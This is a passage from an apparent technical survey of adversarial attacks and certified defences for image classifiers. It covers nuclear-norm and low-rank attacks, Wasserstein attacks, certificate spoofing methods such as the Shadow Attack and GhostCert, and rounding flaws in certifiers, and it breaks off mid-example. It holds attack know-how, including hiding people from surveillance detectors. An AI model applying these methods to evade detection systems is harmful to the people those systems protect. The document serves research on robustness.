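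The remaining argument for FWnucl is that viewers might accept its larger changes more readily. This is plausible, since participants in the study by Sen and colleagues tolerated a much larger l_2 change when it lowered contrast than when it added noise. But Kazemi and colleagues rely on SSIM and their own inspection, and nobody in these experiments asked participants to compare FWnucl images with l_2-attacked ones at the same accuracy.

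Kazemi and colleagues also argue that FWnucl concentrates its perturbations on the pixels that matter to the classifier. They measure the share of a perturbation that falls on pixels with high saliency scores, which estimate how much each pixel affects the prediction. On the l_2-trained ResNet-18, FWnucl and Auto-attack at 8/255 both scored 0.998, so the measure does not distinguish them. The threshold for a high saliency score is lenient and counts about 70% of pixels as important.

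The group version confines each step to one block of pixels, which localises the changes but weakens the attack. At radius 1 it left 74.5% accuracy instead of 32.6%. It needed radius 3 to reduce accuracy to 34.6%, but then it altered only about 225 of the 1,024 pixels. The comparison with two earlier sparse attacks is not usable on CIFAR-10, because the table lists largest pixel changes above 2 for both of them, which is impossible on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Those two columns must use another scale or omit the limits on pixel values.

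FWnucl perturbations transfer poorly between networks. On 4,000 ImageNet images, perturbations computed for one of three standard networks fooled that network at least 99% of the time but the other two only 12% to 18% of the time. An attacker without access to the model's gradients would therefore gain little from computing FWnucl perturbations on a substitute.

### LoRa-PGD with two different budgets

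Savostianova and colleagues tested LoRa-PGD, which fixes the maximum rank in advance, on 5,000 images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each dataset, they attacked a standard network and four publicly available robust ones, with ten steps per attack. Their "robust accuracy" is the share of images whose predicted class stays the same, whether or not it was correct, so it isn't directly comparable with accuracy under attack.

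In one set of experiments, the perturbations from the low-rank attack and ordinary PGD had the same l_2 norm, 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 0.25 on ImageNet. In the other set, they had the same nuclear norm. The table shows the share of predictions that each attack left unchanged, for one robust network from RobustBench per dataset.

| Maximum rank, as a share of full rank | CIFAR-10, equal l_2 | CIFAR-10, equal nuclear norm | ImageNet, equal l_2 | ImageNet, equal nuclear norm |
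|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88.6% | 71.8% | 45.5% | 23.7% |
| 30% | 86.4% | 80.8% | 44.2% | 29.0% |
| 50% | 86.1% | 82.2% | 43.8% | 29.6% |
| Ordinary PGD | 85.0% | 85.0% | 39.9% | 39.9% |

At equal l_2 norm, LoRa-PGD is slightly weaker than PGD on every robust network and gets weaker as the rank falls, as expected of a restricted attack. The loss is small, though. On the robust CIFAR-10 network, perturbations with a rank of about 3 out of 32 come within four points of unrestricted ones. On the standard CIFAR-10 network, LoRa-PGD at half rank did better than PGD by less than one point.

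At equal nuclear norm, LoRa-PGD is much stronger than PGD, and it gets stronger as the rank falls. Savostianova and colleagues say this is because LoRa-PGD can concentrate on the most sensitive patterns, whereas PGD spreads its budget over many. But matching the nuclear norm gives the low-rank attack a larger l_2 budget. On the l_2-trained network of Kazemi and colleagues, perturbations with an l_2 norm of 0.5 had a nuclear norm of 1.05, probably averaged over the colour channels. A rank-three perturbation with the same average nuclear norm must have an l_2 norm of at least 1.05, which is more than twice as large.

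Perturbation size alone could therefore produce the trend in the nuclear-norm columns. Running ordinary PGD at the l_2 norm that LoRa-PGD actually used would separate the effect of size from that of rank. The equal-l_2 experiments are already close to this test, and in them low rank has no advantage against robust networks. The benefit of low rank is that a few patterns achieve nearly the same result with less memory.

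### Hiding people and vehicles in video

Jacob and colleagues compared their video attack with both earlier low-rank attacks. Each attack targeted Mask R-CNN, a widely used object detector, with a single perturbation for the whole clip. The main score is the number of boxes that the detector draws on the attacked clip divided by the number on the original. A score of 0 means that the detector draws no boxes on the attacked clip. The table gives averages over seven scenes from PETS 2009, a surveillance benchmark, and 15 clips from CW4C, a street camera in Michigan.

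| Attack | PETS box ratio | PETS nuclear norm | CW4C box ratio | CW4C nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FWnucl, group version | 1.04 | 36.5 | 0.82 | 39.4 |
| LoRa-PGD, 10% of full rank | 0.94 | 39.6 | 0.48 | 36.1 |
| LoRa-PGD, full rank | 0.63 | 60.3 | 0.34 | 67.9 |
| Jacob and colleagues | 0.06 | 41.3 | 0.19 | 37.9 |
| Jacob and colleagues, rank one | 0.45 | 17.7 | 0.42 | 14.3 |

The new attack has a smaller nuclear norm than full-rank LoRa-PGD but removes far more boxes, so a larger nuclear budget can't explain its success. On the PETS scenes, the rank-one variant, which uses a single pattern per channel, removed more than half of the boxes with less than half the nuclear norm of any earlier attack.

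The comparison with FWnucl is less fair. Jacob and colleagues gave it 30 steps, compared with 100 for their own full attack and LoRa-PGD. They also used its group version, which alters one group of pixels per step and so can alter at most 30 groups in total. That is a severe handicap if the groups are small and the attack has to hide people wherever they appear in the frame. If their code follows the published rule for choosing the group, the error in that rule may have weakened FWnucl further.

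The experiment shows that the choice of optimiser matters a great deal when attacking a detector with no adversarial defence. All of these attacks use low rank or the nuclear norm in some way, so the experiment does not show whether a low-rank perturbation hides objects better than an unstructured one of equal l_2 norm.

### Low rank and low dimension

Liu and colleagues claim more broadly that adversarial perturbations are inherently low-rank. If so, ordinary attacks would already be searching mostly among low-rank perturbations, and the distinction between ordinary and low-rank attacks would matter less. But the claim conflates lying in a small subspace of pixel space with having a low matrix rank.

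The proof concerns only the subspace. If the network is roughly linear near the image, the smallest perturbation that changes the label is a multiple of the difference between the gradients of two class scores, so it lies in the subspace spanned by the class gradients. For ImageNet, that subspace has at most 1,000 dimensions out of 150,528.

A perturbation in such a space can still have full matrix rank, as in the linear model with random-sign weights. Conversely, low-rank perturbations need not all lie in such a space. Every single-pixel change has rank one, but together these changes span pixel space.

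The proof also does not fully support the way Liu and colleagues apply it to iterative attacks. They note that each gradient step stays within a space of this kind, but the class gradients change as the image changes, so ten steps can use ten different spaces. The l_infinity version of PGD also replaces the gradient with its signs, and the result usually lies outside the space. The proof does not show that different images share a subspace, which their black-box attack requires.

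Liu and colleagues' experiments contain better evidence about matrix rank. They computed perturbations for 1,000 images with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that fools the network, and rebuilt each perturbation from its largest 20% of singular values. The median l_2 norm rose from 2.27 to 2.44. Dropping singular values can only shorten a perturbation, so they must have adjusted the result afterwards, probably by scaling it up until it fooled the network again. If so, a fifth of the singular values is enough for an attacker who accepts a perturbation about 7% longer.

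Other measurements also suggest partial concentration. On one MNIST network, Kazemi and colleagues found that Auto-attack perturbations with an l_2 norm of 1 had an average nuclear norm of 2.55. With the same l_2 norm, a rank-one perturbation would have a nuclear norm of 1, and a random pattern of signs on the 28 by 28 grid would have a nuclear norm of about 4.5. By the rank inequality, a nuclear norm of 2.55 requires a rank of at least 7.

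The black-box attack by Liu and colleagues works well. It uses their autoencoder to restrict the search directions of HopSkipJump, an attack that uses only the predicted label. They tested it on 100 correctly classified images per network.

| Network | Median l_2, original attack | Median l_2, restricted attack | Accuracy at l_2 radius 2, original | Accuracy at l_2 radius 2, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
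| Vision Transformer, ImageNet | 1.63 | 1.07 | 39% | 20% |
| ResNet-50, bird species | 2.64 | 0.82 | 66% | 20% |
| ResNet-34, car models | 2.94 | 2.51 | 73% | 59% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50, bird species | 2.95 | 0.88 | 74% | 24% |

On the first bird network, the original attack needed about 10,000 queries to reach 66% accuracy, and the restricted one needed fewer than 1,000. The gains were smaller for two networks with l_infinity adversarial training. At a limit of 4/255, accuracy fell from 58% to 47% on one and from 76% to 59% on the other.

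This success doesn't confirm the proof. When Liu and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis, which finds the best linear subspace for a set of examples, the attack did no better than the original, even though a shared linear subspace should have helped. Their test was weak, though, because they kept 9,024 components from 9,000 images and so barely compressed the gradients. The autoencoder may instead have learned what useful perturbations tend to look like, which can help an attacker whether or not those perturbations have low rank.

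### Training on one set and testing on another

If low-rank attacks expose a separate weakness, training on them should fix it. Kazemi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against FWnucl attacks of radius 1.5 and compared it with networks trained against l_2 and l_infinity attacks. The numbers are percentages of images classified correctly.

| Training | No attack | FWnucl, radius 1 | FWnucl, radius 1.5 | PGD, l_2 radius 1 | Auto-attack, l_2 radius 1 | Auto-attack, 4/255 |
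|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FWnucl, radius 1.5 | 79.59 | 42.84 | 28.22 | 47.87 | 28.91 | 50.10 |
| l_2, radius 0.5 | 89.97 | 33.31 | 11.54 | 41.01 | 33.37 | 61.34 |
| l_infinity, 8/255 | 81.25 | 38.04 | 19.14 | 41.05 | 27.36 | 65.12 |

Under FWnucl attack at radius 1.5, a network trained on FWnucl is about 2.5 times as accurate as the l_2-trained network and 1.5 times as accurate as the l_infinity-trained one. However, it is 10 points less accurate than the l_2-trained network on clean images and 15 points less accurate than the l_infinity-trained one under Auto-attack at 4/255.

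The benefit is probably smaller than it looks. The l_2 network was trained only on perturbations up to length 0.5, so it was at a disadvantage against an attack whose perturbations are several times longer. A network trained at a larger l_2 radius would be a better control.

The nuclear norm also lacks a strong, standardised attack comparable to Auto-attack. In l_2, replacing PGD with Auto-attack lowers the accuracy of the FWnucl-trained network by 19 points, compared with 8 points for the l_2-trained network and 14 for the l_infinity-trained one. Simple attacks overestimate the robustness of the FWnucl-trained network most, so its 28.22% accuracy may fall considerably under a stronger nuclear-norm attack.

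On MNIST, l_infinity training defended against FWnucl attacks at radius 3 better than training on FWnucl did. LeNet, a small network, had 86.04% accuracy under these attacks after l_infinity training at radius 0.3, compared with 74.82% after FWnucl training at radius 1.5 and 77.5% after FWnucl training at radius 3. A larger network was also most accurate at attack radius 3 after l_infinity training.

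The geometry of the balls may explain these results. A uniform change of nuclear norm 3 moves each pixel of an MNIST image by about 0.11, well within the l_infinity training limit of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, a uniform change of nuclear norm 1.5 moves each pixel by 12 brightness steps, exceeding the limit of 8. Robustness seems to transfer to another attack roughly to the extent that the perturbations allowed in training cover it.

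A model can be trained on several perturbation sets at once. In 2020, Maini, Wong and Kolter proposed multi steepest descent (MSD), which tries a step in each norm at every stage of the attack and keeps the one that raises the loss most. Researchers usually score such defences by union accuracy, the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every attack in every norm.

Union accuracy remains low on harder datasets. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines several specialised networks and chooses among them for each input. Its union accuracy against l_1, l_2 and l_infinity attacks on CIFAR-100 is 18.23%, compared with 15.21% for MSD. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it reaches 39.65%, compared with 35.84% for MSD.

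Training for the union of l_p balls could also protect against low-rank attacks if the l_2 ball were large enough. *S2O* (2026), which adds a penalty based on the statistics of a network's weights, tests CIFAR-10 networks at l_2 radii of 0.5 and 1.5. The l_2 ball of radius 1.5 contains the nuclear-norm ball of radius 1.5 if the channels' norms are summed, and of radius 0.87 if each channel may use the full radius. A network that resisted every perturbation in that l_2 ball would also resist FWnucl at those sizes without training on it.

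Most published defences still train on one norm. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench and found that accuracy was on average 23.5 points lower under each model's worst norm than under l_infinity alone. For the l_infinity-trained models, the worst norm was consistently l_1.

### Attacks that the defender did not expect

A defender can't train on every possible attack, so some benchmarks keep the test attacks out of training. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained 48 networks against eight attacks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The unforeseen attacks warped the image, perturbed it within an l_1 ball, altered its JPEG encoding, or added fog, snow or a striped texture called Gabor noise. The l_1 attack used the Frank-Wolfe method because projection onto the l_1 ball is difficult too.

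Kang and colleagues test a network against each attack at six sizes. Its score is its total accuracy across those sizes, as a percentage of the best total among networks trained on that attack, so a network that scores 100 does as well as if it had been trained on the attack. An undefended network averaged 14.0 over the six unforeseen attacks.

Stronger l_infinity training eventually lowered the average score against unforeseen attacks. As the training radius grew from 4 to 32 brightness steps, this average fell from 42.3 to 31.8, even though the score against l_infinity attacks rose from 72.1 to 88.1. Training in l_2 generalised better, with a best average of 50.7.

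The range of perturbation sizes tested also matters. One network trained against l_2 perturbations seemed to resist warping when the distortion was small, but tests with larger distortions showed that its robustness did not transfer. Testing at a single nuclear-norm radius could be misleading in the same way.

*Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2024) added eighteen new attacks to the benchmark. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) uses twelve attacks, including several of this kind as well as l_2 and l_infinity attacks, but no nuclear-norm attack. A network trained only on adversarial snow had 92.02% accuracy under the snow attack, 0.05% under the l_2 attack and 0% under the l_infinity attack.

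Training on JPEG attacks transferred much better, with an average accuracy of 42.3% over the twelve attacks, but only 0.09% of images were still classified correctly under all of them. Adding a regularisation term raised that share to 3.87% and lowered clean accuracy by less than two percentage points. For a network trained on warped images, the same approach raised the share from 0.01% to 4.6%, but clean accuracy fell from 94.06% to 67.79%.

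## Attack experiments on certified models

Researchers can mean three things when they write that an attack evades a certificate. Suppose a smoothed classifier labels a photograph "cat" with a certified l_2 radius of 0.5. A perturbation of length 0.8 that changes the label is outside the certified ball, so the certificate doesn't cover it. A perturbation of length 1.5 might produce an image that the classifier labels "dog" with a certified radius of 0.6. The attacker has then spoofed a certificate, since both certificates are true but the new one is for the wrong label. A perturbation of length 0.3 that changed the label would violate the original certificate. If the certification method is sound, this can happen only because of sampling or rounding errors.

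### FWnucl against smoothed classifiers

Kazemi and colleagues ran FWnucl against three CIFAR-10 networks defended by randomized smoothing with σ = 0.5. They compared certified accuracy at three l_2 radii with accuracy under FWnucl at nuclear-norm radii of the same size. Accuracies are percentages.

| Network | Certified, 0.25 | FWnucl, 0.25 | Certified, 0.5 | FWnucl, 0.5 | Certified, 0.75 | FWnucl, 0.75 |
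|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 52.26 | 48.66 | 39.94 | 38.37 | 27.49 | 28.28 |
| WideResNet | 55.90 | 53.89 | 28.97 | 41.65 | 16.83 | 30.75 |
| ResNet-50 | 50.04 | 49.77 | 37.11 | 38.38 | 24.77 | 27.95 |

Kazemi and colleagues conclude that FWnucl can bring the accuracy of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 down to the certified accuracy, and they note a gap for WideResNet. But accuracy under attack is below certified accuracy in four of the nine comparisons, by as much as 3.6 points for ResNet-18 at radius 0.25. This cannot happen if both accuracies are measured on the same images and the same smoothed classifier, and the attack stays inside the certified ball.

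The most likely explanation is that the attack's perturbations went outside the certified ball. The published perturbation sizes suggest that FWnucl's radius applies to each colour channel separately. An earlier version of the paper, *Generating Structured Adversarial Attacks Using Frank-Wolfe Method* (Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang, 2021), gives further evidence of this, reporting a mean l_2 norm of 1.38 and a mean nuclear norm of only 0.91 for ResNet-18 at radius 1. With a separate limit for each channel, an attack at radius 0.25 can reach an l_2 norm of 0.43. Interpolating between the values in the table gives ResNet-18 a certified accuracy of about 43% at that l_2 radius, well below its 48.66% accuracy under attack. The same check removes the conflict in the other three cases.

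The first of two weaker explanations is that the certified and attacked accuracies come from different test images. With two separate samples of 1,000 images, a gap of 3.6 points would be unremarkable, since the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points. But a single run on 1,000 images cannot produce a figure such as 27.49%, and the two decimal places suggest the full test set of 10,000.

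Sampling error in the certificates is also too small. At the error rate Cohen and colleagues used, at most about 10 certificates in 10,000 would be wrong on average, or 0.1 percentage points. Sampling could matter more on the attack side. If the experimenters classified each attacked image from too few noisy copies, they could easily have misread a close vote as an error.

The test therefore gives no evidence that a smoothing certificate fails or is nearly tight against nuclear-norm attacks. Attacked accuracy close to certified accuracy would show tightness only if the perturbations had stayed inside the certified ball. A more informative experiment would measure the l_2 norm of each finished perturbation and count the label changes among images whose certified radius exceeds that norm. The count should be zero, apart from sampling error.

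Between radius 0.25 and radius 0.5, the WideResNet's certified accuracy falls by 27 points, compared with 12 or 13 for the other networks, but its accuracy under attack falls by about as much as theirs. Its certificates may be unusually loose, or FWnucl may have missed many adversarial examples.

### Attacks far outside the certified range

The other FWnucl experiments used larger radii, mostly on networks without certificates. Smoothing with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies cannot certify an l_2 radius above about 2, so no certificate from this method would cover a typical CIFAR-10 perturbation at nuclear radius 3, which has an l_2 norm of about 3.5. Even at nuclear radius 1, the average largest pixel change is far above the usual certified l_infinity radii of 2/255 to 8/255.

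The same is true on ImageNet, where perturbations at nuclear radius 5 are on average longer than the largest certified radius in Cohen and colleagues' results. Every certificate can still be correct despite a near-total loss of accuracy at these sizes, whatever the rank of the perturbation.

Attacks with no size limit also produce images outside the certified ball, although researchers sometimes describe their success as a broken defence. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) tests generated images on a smoothed ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.5. Accuracy fell from 63.1% on clean images to 37.8% when the attack altered the generator's noise inputs and 21.7% when it altered the style inputs. The paper concludes that the certified defence "is not effective against our attack". This fairly describes the classifier's accuracy, but the certificate does not cover such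 images.

### Moving brightness from pixel to pixel

The Wasserstein distance defines a perturbation set that has a precise size limit but is very different from an l_p ball. It measures the least total movement of pixel brightness needed to turn one image into another. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) uses this distance to attack image classifiers.

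They first scale the image x so that its pixel values sum to 1. A transport plan Π says how much brightness Π_ij moves from pixel i to pixel j, and C_ij is the cost of moving one unit, here the distance between the two pixels. The Wasserstein distance from x to another image z is

W(x, z) = the minimum over Π of Σ Π_ij C_ij,

where the amounts leaving each pixel i (including any that stays put) must sum to x_i and the amounts arriving at each pixel j must sum to z_j.

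In a row of four pixels with values (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), moving 0.1 from the first pixel to the second gives (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2), at a Wasserstein distance of 0.1 from the original. Moving it to the fourth pixel instead gives (0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3), at a distance of 0.3. The two perturbations have the same l_p norm for every p, because each changes two pixels by 0.1. A uniform brightening has a small nuclear norm but is impossible at any Wasserstein radius, because it adds brightness instead of moving it.

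*Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (2020) favours the Wasserstein distance for everyday distortions because it grows roughly in proportion to the strength of common real-world perturbations, while the l_2 distance does not. If a bright dot on a black background moves five pixels instead of one, the Wasserstein distance is five times as large, but the l_2 distance is the same.

A small Wasserstein radius can allow a very large l_2 change. A 32 by 32 channel with an average brightness of 0.5 has a total brightness of 512, so a radius of 0.1 lets an attacker move the equivalent of 51 white pixels by one position. In a high-contrast picture, the attacker could turn 51 white pixels black and 51 black neighbours white, a perturbation with an l_2 norm of about 10.

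#### The attack

Wong and colleagues use PGD, so each step needs a projection onto the Wasserstein ball. An exact projection needs one variable for every pair of pixels, or more than a million for a 32 by 32 channel. They let brightness move only within a 5 by 5 window, which reduces this to about 25,600 variables. They also add an entropy term, which lets them solve the problem by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of a matrix. This variant of the Sinkhorn algorithm typically converged in 30 to 40 rounds on CIFAR-10.

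A standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.7% clean accuracy had 3% accuracy under this attack at radius 0.1. At radius 0.01, the attack fooled it on 25% of the images. Adversarial training against the same kind of attack gave 80.7% clean accuracy and 76% accuracy under attack at radius 0.1.

The Wasserstein attack reduced the accuracy of a network with l_infinity certificates for radius 2/255 only from 66% to 61% at Wasserstein radius 0.1. The network trained against the attack lost about as many points, but started from much higher accuracy. On MNIST, the attack also needed much larger perturbations to make a network certified at l_infinity radius 0.1 fail than it needed for a standard network, but it eventually reduced the certified network's accuracy to zero.

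The l_infinity certificate does not explain this resistance, because the Wasserstein ball contains perturbations far beyond 2/255. The training that made the network certifiable may have made it less sensitive in general. A weak attack may also be part of the explanation. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020) checked the original attack's approximate projections with an exact solver and found that their true Wasserstein distances were always much smaller than the budget. The original attack was therefore substantially weaker than the budget allowed. Every perturbation it found was still valid, but the 61% probably overestimates robust accuracy.

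Wong and colleagues could not simply replace the l_infinity certificate with a Wasserstein one. Most certification methods of the time began with a range of possible values for each pixel, and any single pixel can take an extreme value within a tiny Wasserstein radius. In the 32 by 32 channel above, moving all the brightness of one white pixel to its neighbours changes the image by a Wasserstein distance of only about 0.002. Wasserstein certificates therefore need a different approach, such as Wasserstein smoothing.

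### Certificates attached to the wrong label

A deployed classifier receives only the submitted image, with no original for comparison, and its certificate describes the ball around that image. An attacker can exploit this by moving the image deep into the region of a wrong class, where the certified radius is large.

An attack that changes a certified image's label must move the image outside its certified ball. If the original has certified radius r and the altered image has certified radius r′, their balls cannot overlap, because an image in both would need two labels. The perturbation must therefore be at least r + r′ long. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) shows an ImageNet picture with a certified l_2 radius of 0.13 and an altered version with a wrong label and a certified radius of 0.24, so the two must be at least 0.37 apart.

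#### The Shadow Attack

Ghiasi and colleagues call their method the Shadow Attack. Instead of a norm limit, it uses three penalties to keep a large perturbation inconspicuous:

maximise L(δ) − λ_c C(δ) − λ_tv TV(δ) − λ_s D(δ).

Total variation, TV, measures the differences between neighbouring pixels of the perturbation, so penalising it makes the perturbation smooth. C measures the average absolute change in each colour channel. The attack also has to penalise C because a uniform change has zero total variation, however large it is. D measures how much the changes to red, green and blue differ, so penalising it favours lightening and darkening over shifts of colour. A simpler version of the attack applies one greyscale pattern to all three channels, which makes D zero.

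These penalties do not favour low rank as such. For example, the Shadow Attack would heavily penalise a pattern of alternating light and dark rows, even though that pattern has rank one.

The term L favours perturbations that produce a strong certificate for a wrong class. Against randomized smoothing, the attack generates 400 noisy copies of the image and adjusts a single perturbation, shared by all of them, so that the network assigns the wrong class to as many copies as possible. This enlarges the certified radius. The attacker repeats the process for different wrong classes and keeps the best result.

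The three-channel version found an adversarial example for every image on which the classifier did not abstain, and the greyscale version found one for 98.5% of them. The table compares the average certified l_2 radii of ordinary and attacked images.

| Dataset | σ | Unaltered images | Shadow Attack images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
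| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that the attacked images have larger radii on average, but this is false for ImageNet at the two higher noise levels. To save computation, they tried only ten target classes per ImageNet image, so a fuller search might have done better. Adversarially training the smoothed classifier did not prevent spoofing on CIFAR-10. At σ = 0.5 it raised the average radius of ordinary images to 0.60, but the attacked images still averaged 0.65.

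They also attacked CIFAR-10 networks trained with CROWN-IBP, a method that uses interval bounds to certify l_infinity balls. Here the attack directly increases the margin that the interval bounds guarantee for the wrong class. The published results are error rates. Subtracting them from 100 gives the percentage of ordinary images certified with the correct label and the percentage of attacked images certified with a wrong label.

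| Certified radius | Networks | Ordinary images, correct and certified | Attacked images, wrong and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 9 small | 42.5% | 46.1% |
| 2/255 | 8 large | 46.1% | 50.2% |
| 8/255 | 9 small | 27.9% | 33.1% |
| 8/255 | 8 large | 28.8% | 32.7% |

In each of the four groups, the attacker obtained certificates for wrong labels more often, on average, than ordinary images received certificates for correct labels. The accompanying text gives the attack's success rate at 2/255 as only "roughly 15%", which does not match the published table. An attack designed only to produce a wrong label, without strengthening the certificate, failed about 50% more often on average.

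Ghiasi and colleagues acknowledge that none of these certificates is false. Their attack targets systems that treat a large certified radius as a sign that the label is correct. A certificate does justify the narrower conclusion that the submitted image cannot be a correctly classified image from another class that was altered by less than the certified radius.

### Later spoofing attacks

The Shadow Attack's perturbations are long, so one might hope that spoofing would always leave visible traces. Two later attacks reduce the length.

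*Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses the certificates to guide the search for adversarial examples. Since no adversarial example exists inside a certified ball, the attacker can skip that region and take a larger step. Once the attacker has found an image with a wrong label, they can move it back towards the original by any distance less than its certified radius without losing that label. For example, an altered image at distance 1.0 from the original with a certified radius of 0.2 can move back to just over 0.8. Repeating this shortens the perturbation further.

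Cullen and colleagues report that their attack found the smallest adversarial example 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median perturbation norm by more than 10%. They require the altered image to have a positive certified radius, because a radius of zero might prompt an inspection. The final radius may be small, so the attack is better suited to finding a nearby error than to producing a large certified radius. Comparing the perturbation norm with the original image's certified radius also indicates how tight that certificate is.

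They recommend keeping certificates and class probabilities confidential. This would hinder an attacker who can only query the system, but it would not stop one with white-box access, who can generate noisy copies and compute the certificates independently.

In 2026, Vo, Haq and colleagues presented the GhostCert attack in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*. GhostCert changes only the parts of the image that matter most to the classifier. It combines a map of those parts with object outlines from a segmentation model, then runs PGD within the selected regions under an l_2 budget. In one example, GhostCert and the Shadow Attack both started from an ImageNet picture with a certified radius of 0.40. The Shadow Attack obtained a spoofed radius of 1.14 with a perturbation of length 13.28, whereas GhostCert obtained 1.23 with length 4. No attack on this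 image could obtain a spoofed radius of 1.23 with a perturbation shorter than 1.63, the sum of that radius and the original 0.40.

Vo and colleagues used 100 correctly classified ImageNet images for each combination of model and noise level, with l_2 budgets from 2 to 10. Against a smoothed ensemble of three networks at σ = 0.25, GhostCert succeeded on nearly 100% of images when any wrong label was acceptable, compared with about 40% for the Shadow Attack. When the attacker had to produce a chosen label, GhostCert succeeded on over 80% and the Shadow Attack on just over 20%. Against DensePure, which removes noise with a diffusion model before classifying the image, GhostCert succeeded on 30% to 100% of images at σ = 0.25, depending on the budget.

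The success rate for untargeted attacks counts every misclassified image, even if its certified radius is small. The radii must therefore be compared separately, and those results are less uniform. Against the ensemble at σ = 1, every attack produced smaller average radii than the original images had. Against DensePure, GhostCert's radii were similar to the Shadow Attack's or slightly smaller. An attacker who fails to get a certificate may still make the classifier useless by causing it to abstain. With a budget of 2 at σ = 0.5, targeted GhostCert attacks made a single smoothed network abstain on 84% of images.

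In a user study, people judged GhostCert's images more natural than the Shadow Attack's in 58% to 74% of comparisons, depending on the budget. This supports the claim that GhostCert's changes are less conspicuous than its predecessor's, but showing that they are imperceptible would require a comparison with unaltered images.

### Changes inside the certified ball

Direct searches for violations of a certificate tend to find none when the certificate is sound and the code is correct. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) describes a test that plants special examples, called canaries, in the training data and then tries to drive the trained network to a target label on them. In audits of randomized smoothing and CROWN-IBP, no attack reached its target within a positive certified radius, but the certificates were much weaker for the canaries. Under smoothing, their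 average radius was 0.061, compared with 0.449 for ordinary examples, and under CROWN-IBP, about 4.6% of them had a radius of zero.

The known violations come from sampling and from software. Smoothing certificates have a small permitted error rate, which an attacker might exploit by resubmitting an image until a chance set of noisy copies produces a false certificate. Rounding causes errors that are easier to reproduce. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022), Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein found perturbations inside the computed radius that changed the label, with success rates above 50% on random linear classifiers, up to 23% on a linear MNIST classifier and up to 15% on a neural network. As a remedy, they propose interval arithmetic, which tracks the possible rounding error. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2022) constructs a simple classifier for which the usual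 smoothing code issues false certificates, and gives a corrected procedure. Ordinary programming mistakes can be worse. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (2025), Tobler and colleagues describe a certifier that approved any input whose class scores were all equal, although a tie leaves no margin. By searching for inputs with all scores at zero, they obtained false certificates at any radius they chose on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 models.

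## Certificates from bounds computed on the network

Methods that certify networks for l_p balls need few changes to certify them for nuclear-norm balls. These methods bound how far a perturbation can lower the correct class's lead by measuring the network's coefficients in the dual norm, which is the spectral norm for a nuclear-norm ball.

A brief literature search found no published deterministic certificate computed for a nuclear-norm ball, so the formulas and worked examples for that norm below are derived from published methods for other sets. Kazemi and colleagues propose the ball only for attacks. The closest work on defences is *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations* (Awasthi, Jain and colleagues, 2020), which uses low-rank representations of image data to strengthen certificates, but those certificates cover l_2 and l_infinity perturbations.

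### A linear classifier

Suppose a linear two-class model classifies 2 by 2 images and the winning class leads by 2. The lead's weight matrix W has 3 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The certified radius is the lead divided by the dual norm of W.

| Norm of the perturbation | Dual norm of W | Certified radius | A smallest change that closes the lead (row 1; row 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_infinity | 3 + 4 = 7 | 0.29 | −0.29, 0; 0, −0.29 |
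| l_2 | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 0.40 | −0.24, 0; 0, −0.32 |
| Nuclear | 4 | 0.50 | 0, 0; 0, −0.50 |

The nuclear radius is 1.25 times the l_2 radius. By the rank inequality, this ratio is at most the square root of the rank of W, which is 1.41 here. With more than two classes, each rival class has its own weight matrix and radius, and the certificate is the smallest of these radii.

For colour images, the radius depends on how the attacker's limit combines the channels. Suppose the lead is 2 and the three channels' weight matrices have spectral norms of 4, 3 and 1. If the limit applies to the sum of the channels' nuclear norms, the attacker does best to put the whole perturbation into the first channel, and the radius is 2/4 = 0.5. If each channel has its own limit, the attacker can use all three at once, and the radius is 2/(4 + 3 + 1) = 0.25. If the limit applies to the average, the attacker can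 put three times the stated size into the first channel, and the radius is 2/(3 × 4) ≈ 0.17.

The same calculation applies to a ReLU network inside the region around an image where the network is linear. Croce and Hein compute the distance from the image to the nearest decision boundary and to the nearest edge of this region, dividing by a dual norm each time. If the decision boundary is closer, its distance is the exact radius. Otherwise, the distance to the edge is a valid certificate, though perhaps a small one. A nuclear-norm version would need one spectral norm for each hidden unit and each rival class. It would work well only if the linear regions were large, which usually requires special training.

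### Linear bounds on a ReLU network

Linear relaxation can certify sets that extend beyond one linear region. It finds a linear function that stays below the lead throughout the perturbation set, then minimises that function over the set. If the minimum is positive, the set is certified.

A small network shows the steps. Its input is a 2 by 2 image with every pixel at 0.5, and it has two hidden units. Unit A adds up all four pixels, which gives 2. Unit B adds up the two diagonal pixels and subtracts 1, which gives 0. The correct class's lead is

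ReLU(A) − ReLU(B) − 0.9,

or 1.1 for this image. The following steps certify the nuclear-norm ball of radius 0.5:

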